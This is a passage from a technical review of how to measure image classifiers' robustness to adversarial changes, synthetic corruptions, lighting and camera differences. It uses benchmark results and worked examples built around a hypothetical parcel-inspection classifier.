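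Random noise is a poor guide to this quantity. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, report that it takes very strong random noise to fool most networks, yet for virtually any image there is some tiny change that does. A linear classifier shows how both can be true. Suppose it gives an image with $d$ pixel values the score $w\cdot x+b$ and picks the class from the sign. If every value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel. In the worst case none of them do:

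$$\text{typical random effect}\approx\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2},\qquad \text{worst effect}=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

In a linear model whose weights are all the same size, the worst effect is $\sqrt{d}$ times the typical one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so the ratio is about 388. Deep networks aren't linear and their weights aren't equal, so this ratio only illustrates how much smaller the typical effect can be than the worst one when individual contributions cancel.

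#### Attacks and certificates

Calculating the worst change exactly usually takes too much computation for a deep network, so testers look for upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy instead. An attack, which is a program that searches for a harmful change within the limit, gives an upper bound. Suppose the company's classifier gets 944 of 1,000 photographs right, and an attack finds harmful changes for 300 of the 944. Robust accuracy on this test set is then at most 64.4%. It could be lower, because the attack may have missed harmful changes to some of the other 644 photographs.

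Certification means proving that no change within the limit can alter the answer. For the linear classifier, the proof is a single comparison: the answer is safe if the score is further from zero than $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. For a deep network, the certifier calculates a cautious bound on how far the scores could move. Because the bound is cautious, it will miss some photographs that are in fact safe. If it certifies 510 photographs with the right answer, then

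$$51.0\%\le A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon)\le 64.4\%$$

and 134 photographs remain undecided. A stronger attack would lower the upper figure and a tighter proof would raise the lower one. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from having only 1,000 photographs. (Some methods certify a modified classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. The certificate then applies to the vote, often only with high probability, and not to the original network.)

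Developers often report the upper figure as if it were the robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. An attack may be weak because it stops too early. It may also rely on how the classifier's output responds to small changes. If that output is nearly flat around each image, the attack has no indication of which direction to search, even if a harmful change lies slightly further away. Suppose one classifier keeps 60% accuracy against a weak attack and another keeps 55%. If a stronger attack reduces these to 20% and 50%, the ranking under the weak attack was wrong.

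Hendrycks and Dietterich write that new defences often fail quickly against new attacks, and give the example of Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method that later researchers bypassed. This has happened often enough that the default is to suspect a new defence will fail too.

Some weak attacks can be detected with simple checks. If random noise within the same limit does more damage than the attack, the attack hasn't found the worst case. If the limit is half the brightness scale, an attack could turn every photograph the same shade of grey, so true robust accuracy can't be higher than the share of photographs in the most common class. A much higher measured accuracy means that the attack's search failed. It also helps to run several different attacks and count a photograph as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them.

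#### What each measure leaves out

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, found that clear, formal definitions of robustness were lacking outside work on attacks, where limits on $\|\delta\|_p$ supply them. That precision is useful, but the limit may have little to do with the changes a camera records. If a brighter lamp raises every pixel value by 20, the parcel is as easy to recognise as before, but the photograph is far outside a limit of 4, so a certificate for that limit doesn't cover it.

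Good results on one measure don't ensure good results on the other. Networks can resist random noise and still be vulnerable to attacks. Adversarial Logit Pairing failed against stronger attacks, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it cut the flip probability by about 40% on a small version of ImageNet-P. A company with no reason to expect attackers might therefore have found the method useful, after checking its effect on ordinary accuracy.

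### When the corruptions are already in the training data

ImageNet-C tested how networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs performed under unfamiliar conditions. Many current networks are trained on huge collections from the web, which contain many blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A good score from one of these networks may mean that it can handle new kinds of damage, or only that its training data included the kinds being tested.

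In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a collection of images from the web, for terms related to the ImageNet-C corruptions and found pictures resembling them. They designed six artificial distortions that should be rare on the web, each at five strengths, and applied them to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". For comparison, 19 people saw distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and had another 2 seconds to choose a class. The scores below are the percentages of images classified correctly, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G and EVA02-L were the two best image classifiers in the published results.

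| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Best human | Average human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent lines replace all detail | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Regions and colour channels slide out of place | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
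| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness jumps between neighbouring squares | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover it | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and most of the others, so these 2025 scores are not a current ranking.

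Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions. The average supports this, but most of the models' lead comes from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. On the other three, the best human results average 64.0%, slightly above EVA02-L's 63.3% and well above EVA-G's 57.7%. Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so the "best human" column combines results from different people.

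The covering distortions raise another problem. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that models classify some of these images correctly from the visible background, for example by guessing "boat" when they see water. In the parcel warehouse, a model could similarly rely on the mat.

It is also hard to prove that a distortion is new to a network. Li's team reports two measurements in addition to the search. Models are less accurate on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, and the feature distance from LAION images is larger for LAION-C (about 70) than for ImageNet-C (about 40). The lower accuracy is weak evidence of novelty, because an object that is 90% covered by stickers is hard to recognise even if the network has seen stickers before. The feature distance is better evidence, although it depends on the encoder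 used to compute it.

In a further experiment, extra training on photographs with the LAION-C distortions raised one network's accuracy from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. The distorted images therefore contained enough information for the network to classify them much more accurately than it had before the extra training. If developers start training on these distortions, LAION-C will stop measuring robustness to unfamiliar ones, as ImageNet-C has.

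### Current encoders and multimodal models

On ImageNet-C itself, scores have improved enormously. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image encoder from Meta and compares it with others by training a simple linear classifier on each one's features:

| Encoder | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | Error on ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
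| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |

ResNet-50's corruption error in 2019 was 76.7 relative to AlexNet, or about 61% as a plain average, so the gain is large on either scale. Accuracy on clean photographs is a poor guide to how these models rank on corrupted ones. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv3 on clean photographs but makes 50% more errors on corrupted ones. Encoders like these learn from web images, so their scores are better evidence of robustness to familiar corruptions than to new ones.

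Multimodal models answer questions about images, usually by feeding the output of an image encoder into a language model. Their accuracy can drop more on mildly distorted images than on images that look much worse. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three severities. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. Mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1 points, more than severe glass blur did. Resampling and stretching lowered individual models' accuracy by up to 34 points.

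Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and mirroring it lowered them by 6.9. Some of this drop may not be due to weaknesses in the models, because mirroring a picture changes the correct answer to questions such as which object is on the left.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of gradual failure. The multimodal model LLaVA described one photograph under increasing levels of glass blur, using three encoders designed to resist attacks. When the blur was mild, it described a table with a vase of flowers with all three encoders. By the fourth level, with two of the encoders, it no longer mentioned the table and mentioned a window instead. This is only one photograph, but it shows that resistance to attacks needn't extend to blur.

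Saxena and colleagues used several measures, and a different model among the nine in their main comparison does best in each column below. "Harmless mild changes" is the share of low-severity changes that lower the score by at most one point. The mCE columns use the least accurate model on each question set as the reference. MMMU-Pro consists of university-level questions with pictures.

| Model | Largest drop, MMBench (points) | Harmless mild changes, MMBench | mCE, MMBench | mCE, MMMU-Pro |
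| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | **26.3** | 88.1% | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| Molmo2-8B | 33.9 | **90.5%** | 78.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.4 | 88.1% | **62.9%** | 89.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 29.4 | 88.1% | 92.0% | **85.0%** |

Of the nine models, Molmo2-8B is unharmed by the largest number of mild changes, but it also has the largest single drop in accuracy. The mCE figures mostly reflect the models' accuracy on clean data. Qwen3-VL-30B gets 9.3% of clean MMBench questions wrong and the reference model gets 14.7% wrong. The ratio of these error rates is 63%, almost exactly Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE. For InternVL3.5-14B, the ratio is 91% and the mCE is 92%.

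A model can also look robust because it barely uses the images. On MMMU-Pro, removing the image lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher with damaged images than with clean ones, but that difference is fewer than three of the 532 questions and could easily be chance.

### Choices that can reverse a ranking

**Severity.** *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. This is reasonable, but it can change which classifier ranks first. For example, a rival to the model in the worked example might have errors of 15, 20, 28, 42 and 75% at severities 1 to 5. Over all five severities, the model has the lower corruption error, at 48.6% to the rival's 51.4%. Without severity 5, the rival has the lower corruption error, at 40.4% to the model's 44.2%.

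The choice of baseline model determines how much each corruption counts in a classifier's average score. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong, which is true if the aim is to put different corruptions on a common scale. Their baseline, AlexNet, had an average error of 88.6% on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness changes, so an extra mistake on brightness counts about 1.6 times as much. Suppose classifier M has errors of 40% on noise and 30% on brightness, and N has 48% and 24%. M has the lower plain average, at 35% compared with 36% for N. After each error is divided by AlexNet's, N has the lower average, at 48.3% compared with 49.1% for M.

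The effect is stronger for relative corruption error, where the divisor can be small. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only 17 points on average. SqueezeNet, a small network, had a relative corruption error of 229% on JPEG compression, which contributed 15 points to its average over the 15 corruptions.

The damage a perturbation does depends on image size. A blur that spreads each point over 8 pixels does more damage to a picture 224 pixels wide than to one 512 pixels wide. Test results also depend on whether the tester adds noise before or after resizing. If a 448-pixel image has noise with a standard deviation of 40, halving its width and height averages each group of four pixels into one and reduces the noise to 20. Suppose network P takes 224-pixel images and misclassifies 30% of them at a noise level of 40 and 20% at a level of 20, while network Q takes 448-pixel images and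 misclassifies 25% at a level of 40. If the tester adds the noise after resizing, both networks receive noise of 40 and Q has the lower error rate. If the tester adds it before resizing, P receives noise of only 20 and has the lower error rate. The *DINOv3* comparison used images of 448 or 512 pixels, depending on the encoder, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with older ones at 224.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) averages mCE over four sets of corrupted photographs. Two of the sets apply the same 15 corruptions to different photographs, so those 15 make up half of the final score and 22 newer corruptions make up the other half. This favours methods that suit the original 15. The choice of corruptions can also change which model ranks first. On LAION-C, EVA-G has the best average over all six distortions, but EVA02-L leads on each of the first three. Averages also hide specific weaknesses.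 *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 84 CLIP models in which the encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur.

For the parcel company, blur from a moving conveyor belt probably matters more than snow, so it would do better to choose a few relevant corruptions and look at each result separately. It could also use these corruptions to decide which parcels to photograph again under real conditions. Wei and colleagues tested this approach on existing datasets of images re-photographed from screens and from prints. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the 20% of images with the least reliable results under synthetic corruption included 67% of the failures on the screen photographs and 45% of those on the prints, both under mild conditions.

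## Measuring the effect of lighting and camera changes

To measure how dim light or a new camera affects a classifier, a tester can photograph the same objects again under those conditions. This is much slower than editing the existing test photographs, but the two methods can give different results because a camera changes an image in several stages before saving it, and most of those changes are hard to reproduce by editing.

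### From light to image file

| Stage | What it can change | What editing a finished image misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Brightness, colour, shadows, glare | Shadows depend on the object's shape, which a flat image doesn't contain |
| Lens | Focus, distortion | Blur depends on how far away each point is |
| Exposure | Brightness, motion blur, lost highlights and shadows | Detail that the sensor never recorded can't come back |
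| Sensor | Random noise | Real noise depends on the light and passes through all the later stages |
| In-camera processing | Colour balance, contrast, sharpness, smoothing | The steps vary with the camera and the scene, and outsiders can rarely see them |
| Compression | Loss of fine detail | The file has already lost some detail once |

Three camera settings control the brightness of a photograph: aperture (the size of the lens opening), shutter speed (how long the sensor collects light) and ISO (how sensitive the sensor is to light). *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) explains that each has a side effect. A wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, a slower shutter blurs moving objects, and a higher ISO can add noise. Suppose a conveyor belt carries parcels at half a metre per second. With a shutter speed of 1/250 of a second,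 each parcel moves 2 mm during the exposure. If the light drops from 500 to 100 lux, the camera can keep the same brightness by slowing the shutter to 1/50 of a second, but the parcel then moves 10 mm, and the blur could hide a small tear.

Dim light also makes an image noisier, because light arrives as separate photons whose number varies by chance. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the standard deviation of the count is $\sqrt{N}$, so the noise relative to the signal is $1/\sqrt{N}$. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons at 500 lux has 1% noise. At 100 lux, with the same settings, it collects 2,000 and has 2.2% noise. Darkening the 500-lux photograph by multiplying its pixel values by 0.2 would leave the noise at 1%. The brightness would probably be wrong too, because pixel values in a finished photograph aren't usually proportional to the light.

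Editing also can't restore detail lost to overexposure. If glare on the packing tape pushes every pixel in a patch to the maximum value of 255, darkening the photograph turns the patch a uniform grey.

Researchers still use edited images as a substitute for photographs taken in dim light. *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026), for example, tests how bird classifiers handle darkness by lowering the brightness of existing images. This can show whether a classifier depends on overall brightness, but not how well it would classify a real photograph taken at dusk.

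The processing inside the camera is the hardest stage to imitate. *Domain Adaptation for Camera-Specific Image Characteristics using Shallow Discriminators* (2025) describes a camera's characteristic look as an unknown combination of distortions from the whole imaging chain. *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), on improving phone photographs, reports that processing varies so much between manufacturers that companies commonly train a separate model for each device. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) lists software updates among the possible sources of differences between devices, so even one phone can change over time.

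### Instability across phones

Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, measured how much the choice of phone affects a classifier's answers. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and each phone photographed them from five angles. The same MobileNetV2 model, a small image classifier, then classified all the photographs.

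Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%. But for 14–17% of the pictures, it was right with at least one phone and wrong with at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this share the instability. With $e_i(m)$ again equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, their definition amounts to

$$I=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\max_m e_i(m)-\min_m e_i(m)\Bigr]$$

The bracket is 1 when the answer is right under some conditions and wrong under others, and 0 when it is always right or always wrong.

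Suppose the parcel company photographs 1,000 parcels with both cameras and gets these results:

| | Right with camera B | Wrong with camera B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right with camera A | 860 | 60 |
| Wrong with camera A | 50 | 30 |

Accuracy is 92% with camera A and 91% with camera B, and instability is 11%. The two accuracies alone are consistent with any instability from 1% (if switching to camera B only added mistakes) to 17% (if the classifier never got the same parcel wrong with both cameras). The 1-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so it could easily be due to chance. The 110 changed answers would matter most if the company compared photographs from the two ends of a journey.

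Instability depends on the number of conditions compared. Adding another phone can make a stable item unstable but never the reverse, so an instability figure for five phones isn't comparable with one for two phones.

#### Where the instability comes from

Cidon and colleagues tested individual stages separately. They started with unprocessed ("raw") photographs from an iPhone and a Samsung phone and varied one step at a time:

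| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Program that converts the raw file (ImageMagick or Photoshop) | 54.8% and 50.0% | 14.1% |

They conclude that compression can cause about 5–10% instability and in-camera processing about 14%. These are percentages of all images, from separate experiments, so they can't be added to explain the 14–17%. The figure for processing is indirect, because the team couldn't access any phone's full processing and used two desktop programs instead. In a further test, five phones classified identical image files, and only 0.64% of the answers were unstable. This instability seems to have come from differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files, since it disappeared with PNG files.

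Some instability occurs with a single camera. In one example, a phone took two photographs of a water bottle about a second apart without anyone touching it, and the classifier labelled one a bubble and the other a water bottle. Most unstable pictures had low confidence scores, so a slight change was enough to alter the answer. For another group of pictures, the classifier was very confident with one phone but not with another.

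#### Fine-tuning on pairs of photographs

To reduce instability, Cidon and colleagues trained the classifier further on Samsung photographs with an extra penalty. For a photograph $x$ and a second version $x'$ of the same picture, one form of the loss was

$$L=L_0(x)+\alpha\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_2$$

where $L_0$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f$ gives the features just before the network's final layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is small when both versions produce similar features.

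Instability between the two phones fell to 3.9% with the matching iPhone photographs as $x'$. It was 4.2% with only ten iPhone photographs per class. It was 4.5% with random changes to colour, contrast and compression, which used no iPhone photographs and a different form of the penalty.

The paper describes its best result as a reduction in instability of about 75%, which is consistent with a starting level of roughly 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty had already lowered instability to 7.2%, so the paired photographs account for a reduction of about 46% from that level. The result covers two phones and five kinds of object, and the classifier was trained on photographs from both phones.

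### Cameras as a spurious feature

Changing the camera can reduce a classifier's accuracy more when the type of camera is correlated with the class in the training data. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 image encoders keep information about how a photograph was made. They hid the central 95% of each image, so that little of the subject remained, and trained a linear classifier on the encoder's features to name the camera's manufacturer. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, and more than 30% with some of them, compared with 11% for guessing.

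To see whether these traces affect other tasks, the team photographed 730 scenes with both a modern phone and an older digital camera. The encoder had to match a photograph with the other camera's picture of the same scene. This was harder when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the original photograph, and an encoder with a nearly perfect score could drop below 85%.

In a similar test with compression and sharpening, accuracy hardly changed when all the training images differed from the test image in the same way. Some encoders lost much more accuracy when only the images of the correct class differed. For the parcel company, adding photographs from camera B could therefore make its classifier less accurate if most of them show damaged parcels.

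Large pre-trained encoders don't remove the problem in medical images either. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) tested eye-disease classifiers that used features from such an encoder. Some did much worse on images from the other make of camera, while others hardly changed. Image quality also differed between the two makes, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the camera.

### Changing the light and the exposure

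Cidon's experiment kept the lighting fixed, and the phones set their cameras automatically. Baek, Park and colleagues varied both the lighting and the camera settings to build ImageNet-ES. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographed each one with two lamps on and with the lamps off. The test half uses 27 combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, plus five shots with auto exposure, in which the camera adjusts the settings automatically. The full dataset has 202,000 photographs.

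| Model | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

Baek and colleagues found that turning the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4–4.4 points with auto exposure, but by up to 18.2 points when the camera kept the same manual setting. The exposure settings therefore affected accuracy much more than the lamps did in this experiment, although the lamps had limited influence because the screen produced its own light.

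The dataset also gives direct evidence that digitally edited images are a poor substitute for real recaptures. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 with strong digital distortions raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 49.6% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training images with real recaptures, without the digital distortions, raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES to 55.8%. Another ResNet-50, whose original training included digital distortions, scored 11 points higher than the standard one on the manual settings, but it had also been trained on a larger dataset.

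#### Choosing settings to suit the classifier

Auto exposure aims for photographs that look good to people. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, propose choosing the settings for the classifier instead. Their method, Lens, photographs a scene $s$ with several settings $p$, runs the classifier on every photograph, and keeps the one with the highest confidence:

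$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\;\max_{c}\;P_\theta(c\mid x_{s,p})$$

where $P_\theta(c\mid x_{s,p})$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $c$. Lens needs no labels or further training.

They tested it on ImageNet-ES and on a new dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, for which they printed 1,000 pictures on plastic banners. Unlike a screen, a banner is visible only by the light it reflects. The team photographed each one under six arrangements of two lamps, making 192,000 photographs. Averaged over 12 models, the accuracies were:

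| Choice of settings | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES Diverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of 27 manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single manual setting | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Right with at least one setting | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by more than 25 points on both datasets. But on the printed pictures, it was only 1.5 points better than a fixed setting that the researchers had picked after seeing the results.

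The last row also gives a lower limit for instability, which is the share of images classified correctly under at least one setting minus the share classified correctly under every setting. The second share can't exceed the average accuracy, so instability across the 27 settings is at least 29.8% on ImageNet-ES and 55.9% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Many of these settings produce nearly black or white images that no company would use, so the figures mostly reflect how wide the range of settings is.

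Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.4 seconds, during which a parcel on the belt would move 1.2 metres. Using only the 18 quickest settings cuts the time to 0.16 seconds. This didn't reduce one model's accuracy on ImageNet-ES, but lowered it by about 8 points on the printed pictures. Lens also relies on confidence being a good guide to correctness, which Baek and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. If a parcel classifier relied on the mat, Lens might choose the photograph in which the mat's blue was clearest.

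#### The retest with larger prints

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) repeated the printed test with 20 of the 1,000 pictures. They didn't have the original print files, so they reconstructed the set-up from the published description. They then varied the print size and camera zoom, and finally replaced the prints with four real objects (replicas of a dog, a frog and two cars).

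| Photographs | Auto exposure | Lens | Right with at least one setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same 20 pictures, original dataset | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 97.9% |

Most of the small prints were about 2 cm wide, while the large ones were 13 cm wide. Enlarging the prints raised accuracy with auto exposure by 32 points, with the lights and manual settings unchanged. The cropped pictures in the original dataset have about as many pixels as Yuan's small prints, so much of that dataset's difficulty may come from print size rather than lighting.

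Lens's advantage over auto exposure also disappeared. The reason isn't clear, but Yuan and colleagues suggest that the original camera may have set its exposure for the whole white page, leaving the small picture in the middle too dark. The camera, lamps and print quality also differed. Twenty pictures and four objects are too few to establish that auto exposure is better in general, and with real objects each model's score comes from only 12 combinations of object and lighting. But the retest is good evidence that a large gain in one set-up may not carry over to another. Judging by the last column, better settings could still help a lot, if someone can find a reliable way to choose them.

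### Camera settings in training data and with real objects

Unusual exposures cause trouble partly because they are rare in training data. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) examined the camera settings recorded in 13 popular image datasets, which contain about 1.3 billion images. Only 44.7 million images, or 3.3%, had a record of all three exposure settings. Of these, about 72% used some form of automatic exposure, and the settings clustered around a few common values. Most were taken in well-lit places. Websites often strip this information from files, and the images without full records could follow a different pattern.

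Kotseruba and Tsotsos then built a test set with settings spread evenly over a wide range. It has 37,558 photographs of 100 arrangements of real objects, such as cups, ties and keyboards, at 1,000 lux and at 10 lux. To group photographs by brightness, they used the exposure value

$$\mathrm{EV}=\log_2\frac{N^2}{t}-\log_2\frac{S}{100}$$

where $N$ is the aperture's f-number (smaller for a wider opening), $t$ is the exposure time in seconds and $S$ is the ISO. For example, f/8 for 1/125 of a second at ISO 400 gives an EV of about 11, and so does f/5.6 for 1/250 of a second. They compared each EV with that of the camera's automatic choice under the same lamps. Each step away from it doubles or halves the exposure.

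Of the 23 classifiers tested, only two had an average accuracy on SNAP comparable to their accuracy on ImageNet. The others were 10 to 50 points lower. Exposure explains a large part of this drop, because eight of the ten best models matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy when the exposure was within two steps of the automatic choice. Some of the rest comes from ImageNet's content rather than the camera. Its photographs of phones mostly show old designs, so many models mistook modern phones for iPods.

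Classifiers made more errors on underexposed photographs than on overexposed ones, but models that also had to locate the objects did worse on overexposed ones. A company can't assume that too much light is safer than too little without testing models on its own task.

#### Sensitivity to small changes in settings

Photographs taken with different camera settings can look almost identical if their exposure is the same. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped such photographs of the same scene and, for each group, divided the standard deviation of a model's results by their mean. A model's parameter sensitivity is the percentage of groups in which this ratio is above 1. Parameter sensitivity was over 20% for some classifiers and nearly 10% for the five best.

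This measure misses a lot of inconsistency. If a model is right on a share $p$ of the photographs in a group, the ratio is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which is above 1 only when $p$ is below one half. A group with four right answers out of ten counts as sensitive, but a group with eight out of ten does not. Instability would count both. The share of groups with at least one changed answer must therefore be at least as high as the published figures, and is probably higher.

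#### Comparison with people

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also asked 43 people and 13 multimodal models to name or count the objects. People saw each photograph for 0.2 seconds, followed by a pattern that limited further processing. They averaged 66% accuracy, and four of the models matched or exceeded that. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 77%.

People and models had different strengths, which the averages don't show. On well-exposed photographs, people reached 89% and the three best models 77–80%. People also did better than nearly all the models on overexposed photographs. On very dark ones, people did no better than chance because the screen looked black to them. A model receives the pixel values directly, so it can use differences too small for a person to see on a monitor. Someone who checks test photographs by eye may therefore reject dark ones that a classifier can handle. The models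 tested were small open ones from around 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Simulating capture conditions from real photographs

Recapturing thousands of images takes a lot of work, so Kim, Baek and Kim (2026), in *ImageNet-sES*, tried to learn the effect of each condition from fewer real photographs. For each of 128 combinations of lighting and camera settings in ImageNet-ES, they used 200 recaptured photographs to train a CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one style to another without matched pairs. They then applied all 128 networks to 800 new pictures, producing 102,400 simulated photographs.

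The paper checked the realism of its simulated photographs by comparing features from the early layers of an image network. The simulated photographs were much closer to the real recaptures than ImageNet-C's corrupted images were. The paper's text gives a figure of up to 18 times closer, but the distances in its plotted example give ratios of about 4 to 6. The comparison uses only four pictures from one class, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

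The effect on training is a more useful test. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 after replacing half of its training pictures with either real or simulated recaptures:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES Diverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pictures only | 49.6% | 12.3% |
| Half real recaptures | 55.5% | 17.6% |
| Half simulated recaptures | 54.7% | 16.0% |

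Simulated images produced 87% of the gain from real photographs on ImageNet-ES and 69% on the more varied dataset. For each dataset, Kim and colleagues trained the simulators on photographs from the same set-up that produced the test images. The simulators could have learned the look of the screen or the banners along with the effects of light and exposure, so the gain might be smaller with real objects.

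The method's two common faults are changing an image less than the real condition would and adding false colours. It also needs 200 real photographs of each condition, which comes to 25,600 for 128 conditions. The parcel company has only a few conditions to cover, so 200 photographs of each would be manageable. The company could use the simulated images for training, but a simulator's errors would make them poor evidence for a pass or fail.

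### A test for the parcel classifier

The company's requirement covers two cameras and light from 100 to 1,000 lux. The company could photograph the same 2,400 parcels with each camera at 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 lux, giving eight conditions and 19,200 photographs. Half the parcels should be damaged, and half of each class should be on a mat.

Every class should appear under every condition, because a network can handle a class and a condition separately but fail on the combination. In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations*, Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues (2021) trained networks on photographs of five objects under five kinds of lighting. They left out some combinations of object and lighting, but every object and every kind of lighting appeared in the training data. Even when only one combination in five was missing, accuracy on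 the missing ones was more than 10 points lower. Leaving out more combinations increased the drop, although the number of training photographs stayed the same.

**What to hold fixed.** The parcel's position, the camera's distance, angle and zoom, the cropping, any resizing and the classifier should all stay the same. Yuan's results show how much the object's size in the frame can matter. If the two cameras have different lenses, testing each one as the warehouse will install it is the right choice for the company's requirement. Matching the framing would help to explain a failure.

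A similar decision is whether to leave auto exposure on. If the camera compensates for dim light, the photographs at 100 and 500 lux may be equally bright, and the test measures the camera and classifier together, which is what the company needs to know before using them. The company can test the classifier's own robustness to light by locking the exposure at the setting used for the training data, as *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), a study of robot arms, recommends. Running both tests would show how much the result depends on the camera's automatic adjustment.

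A record of the lighting needs the light's colour and direction as well as its brightness in lux. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026), which tests systems that look for fake faces in selfies, reports all three. Two of its conditions were both 600–650 lux, but one had bluish light at about 6,200 K (kelvin, the unit of colour temperature) and the other yellowish light at about 3,300 K. The robot study also lists exposure mode, white balance and several other camera settings, some of which can reset without notice when someone reconnects the camera. It recommends comparing the colours and brightness of new images with those of the training data. In its experiment, images taken at the original light level had drifted further in colour than the low-light ones.

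The order of the photographs matters too. The robot study tested normal light on one day and low light on the next, so anything else that changed overnight could have affected the result. The parcel company can avoid this by varying the order of the conditions from batch to batch.

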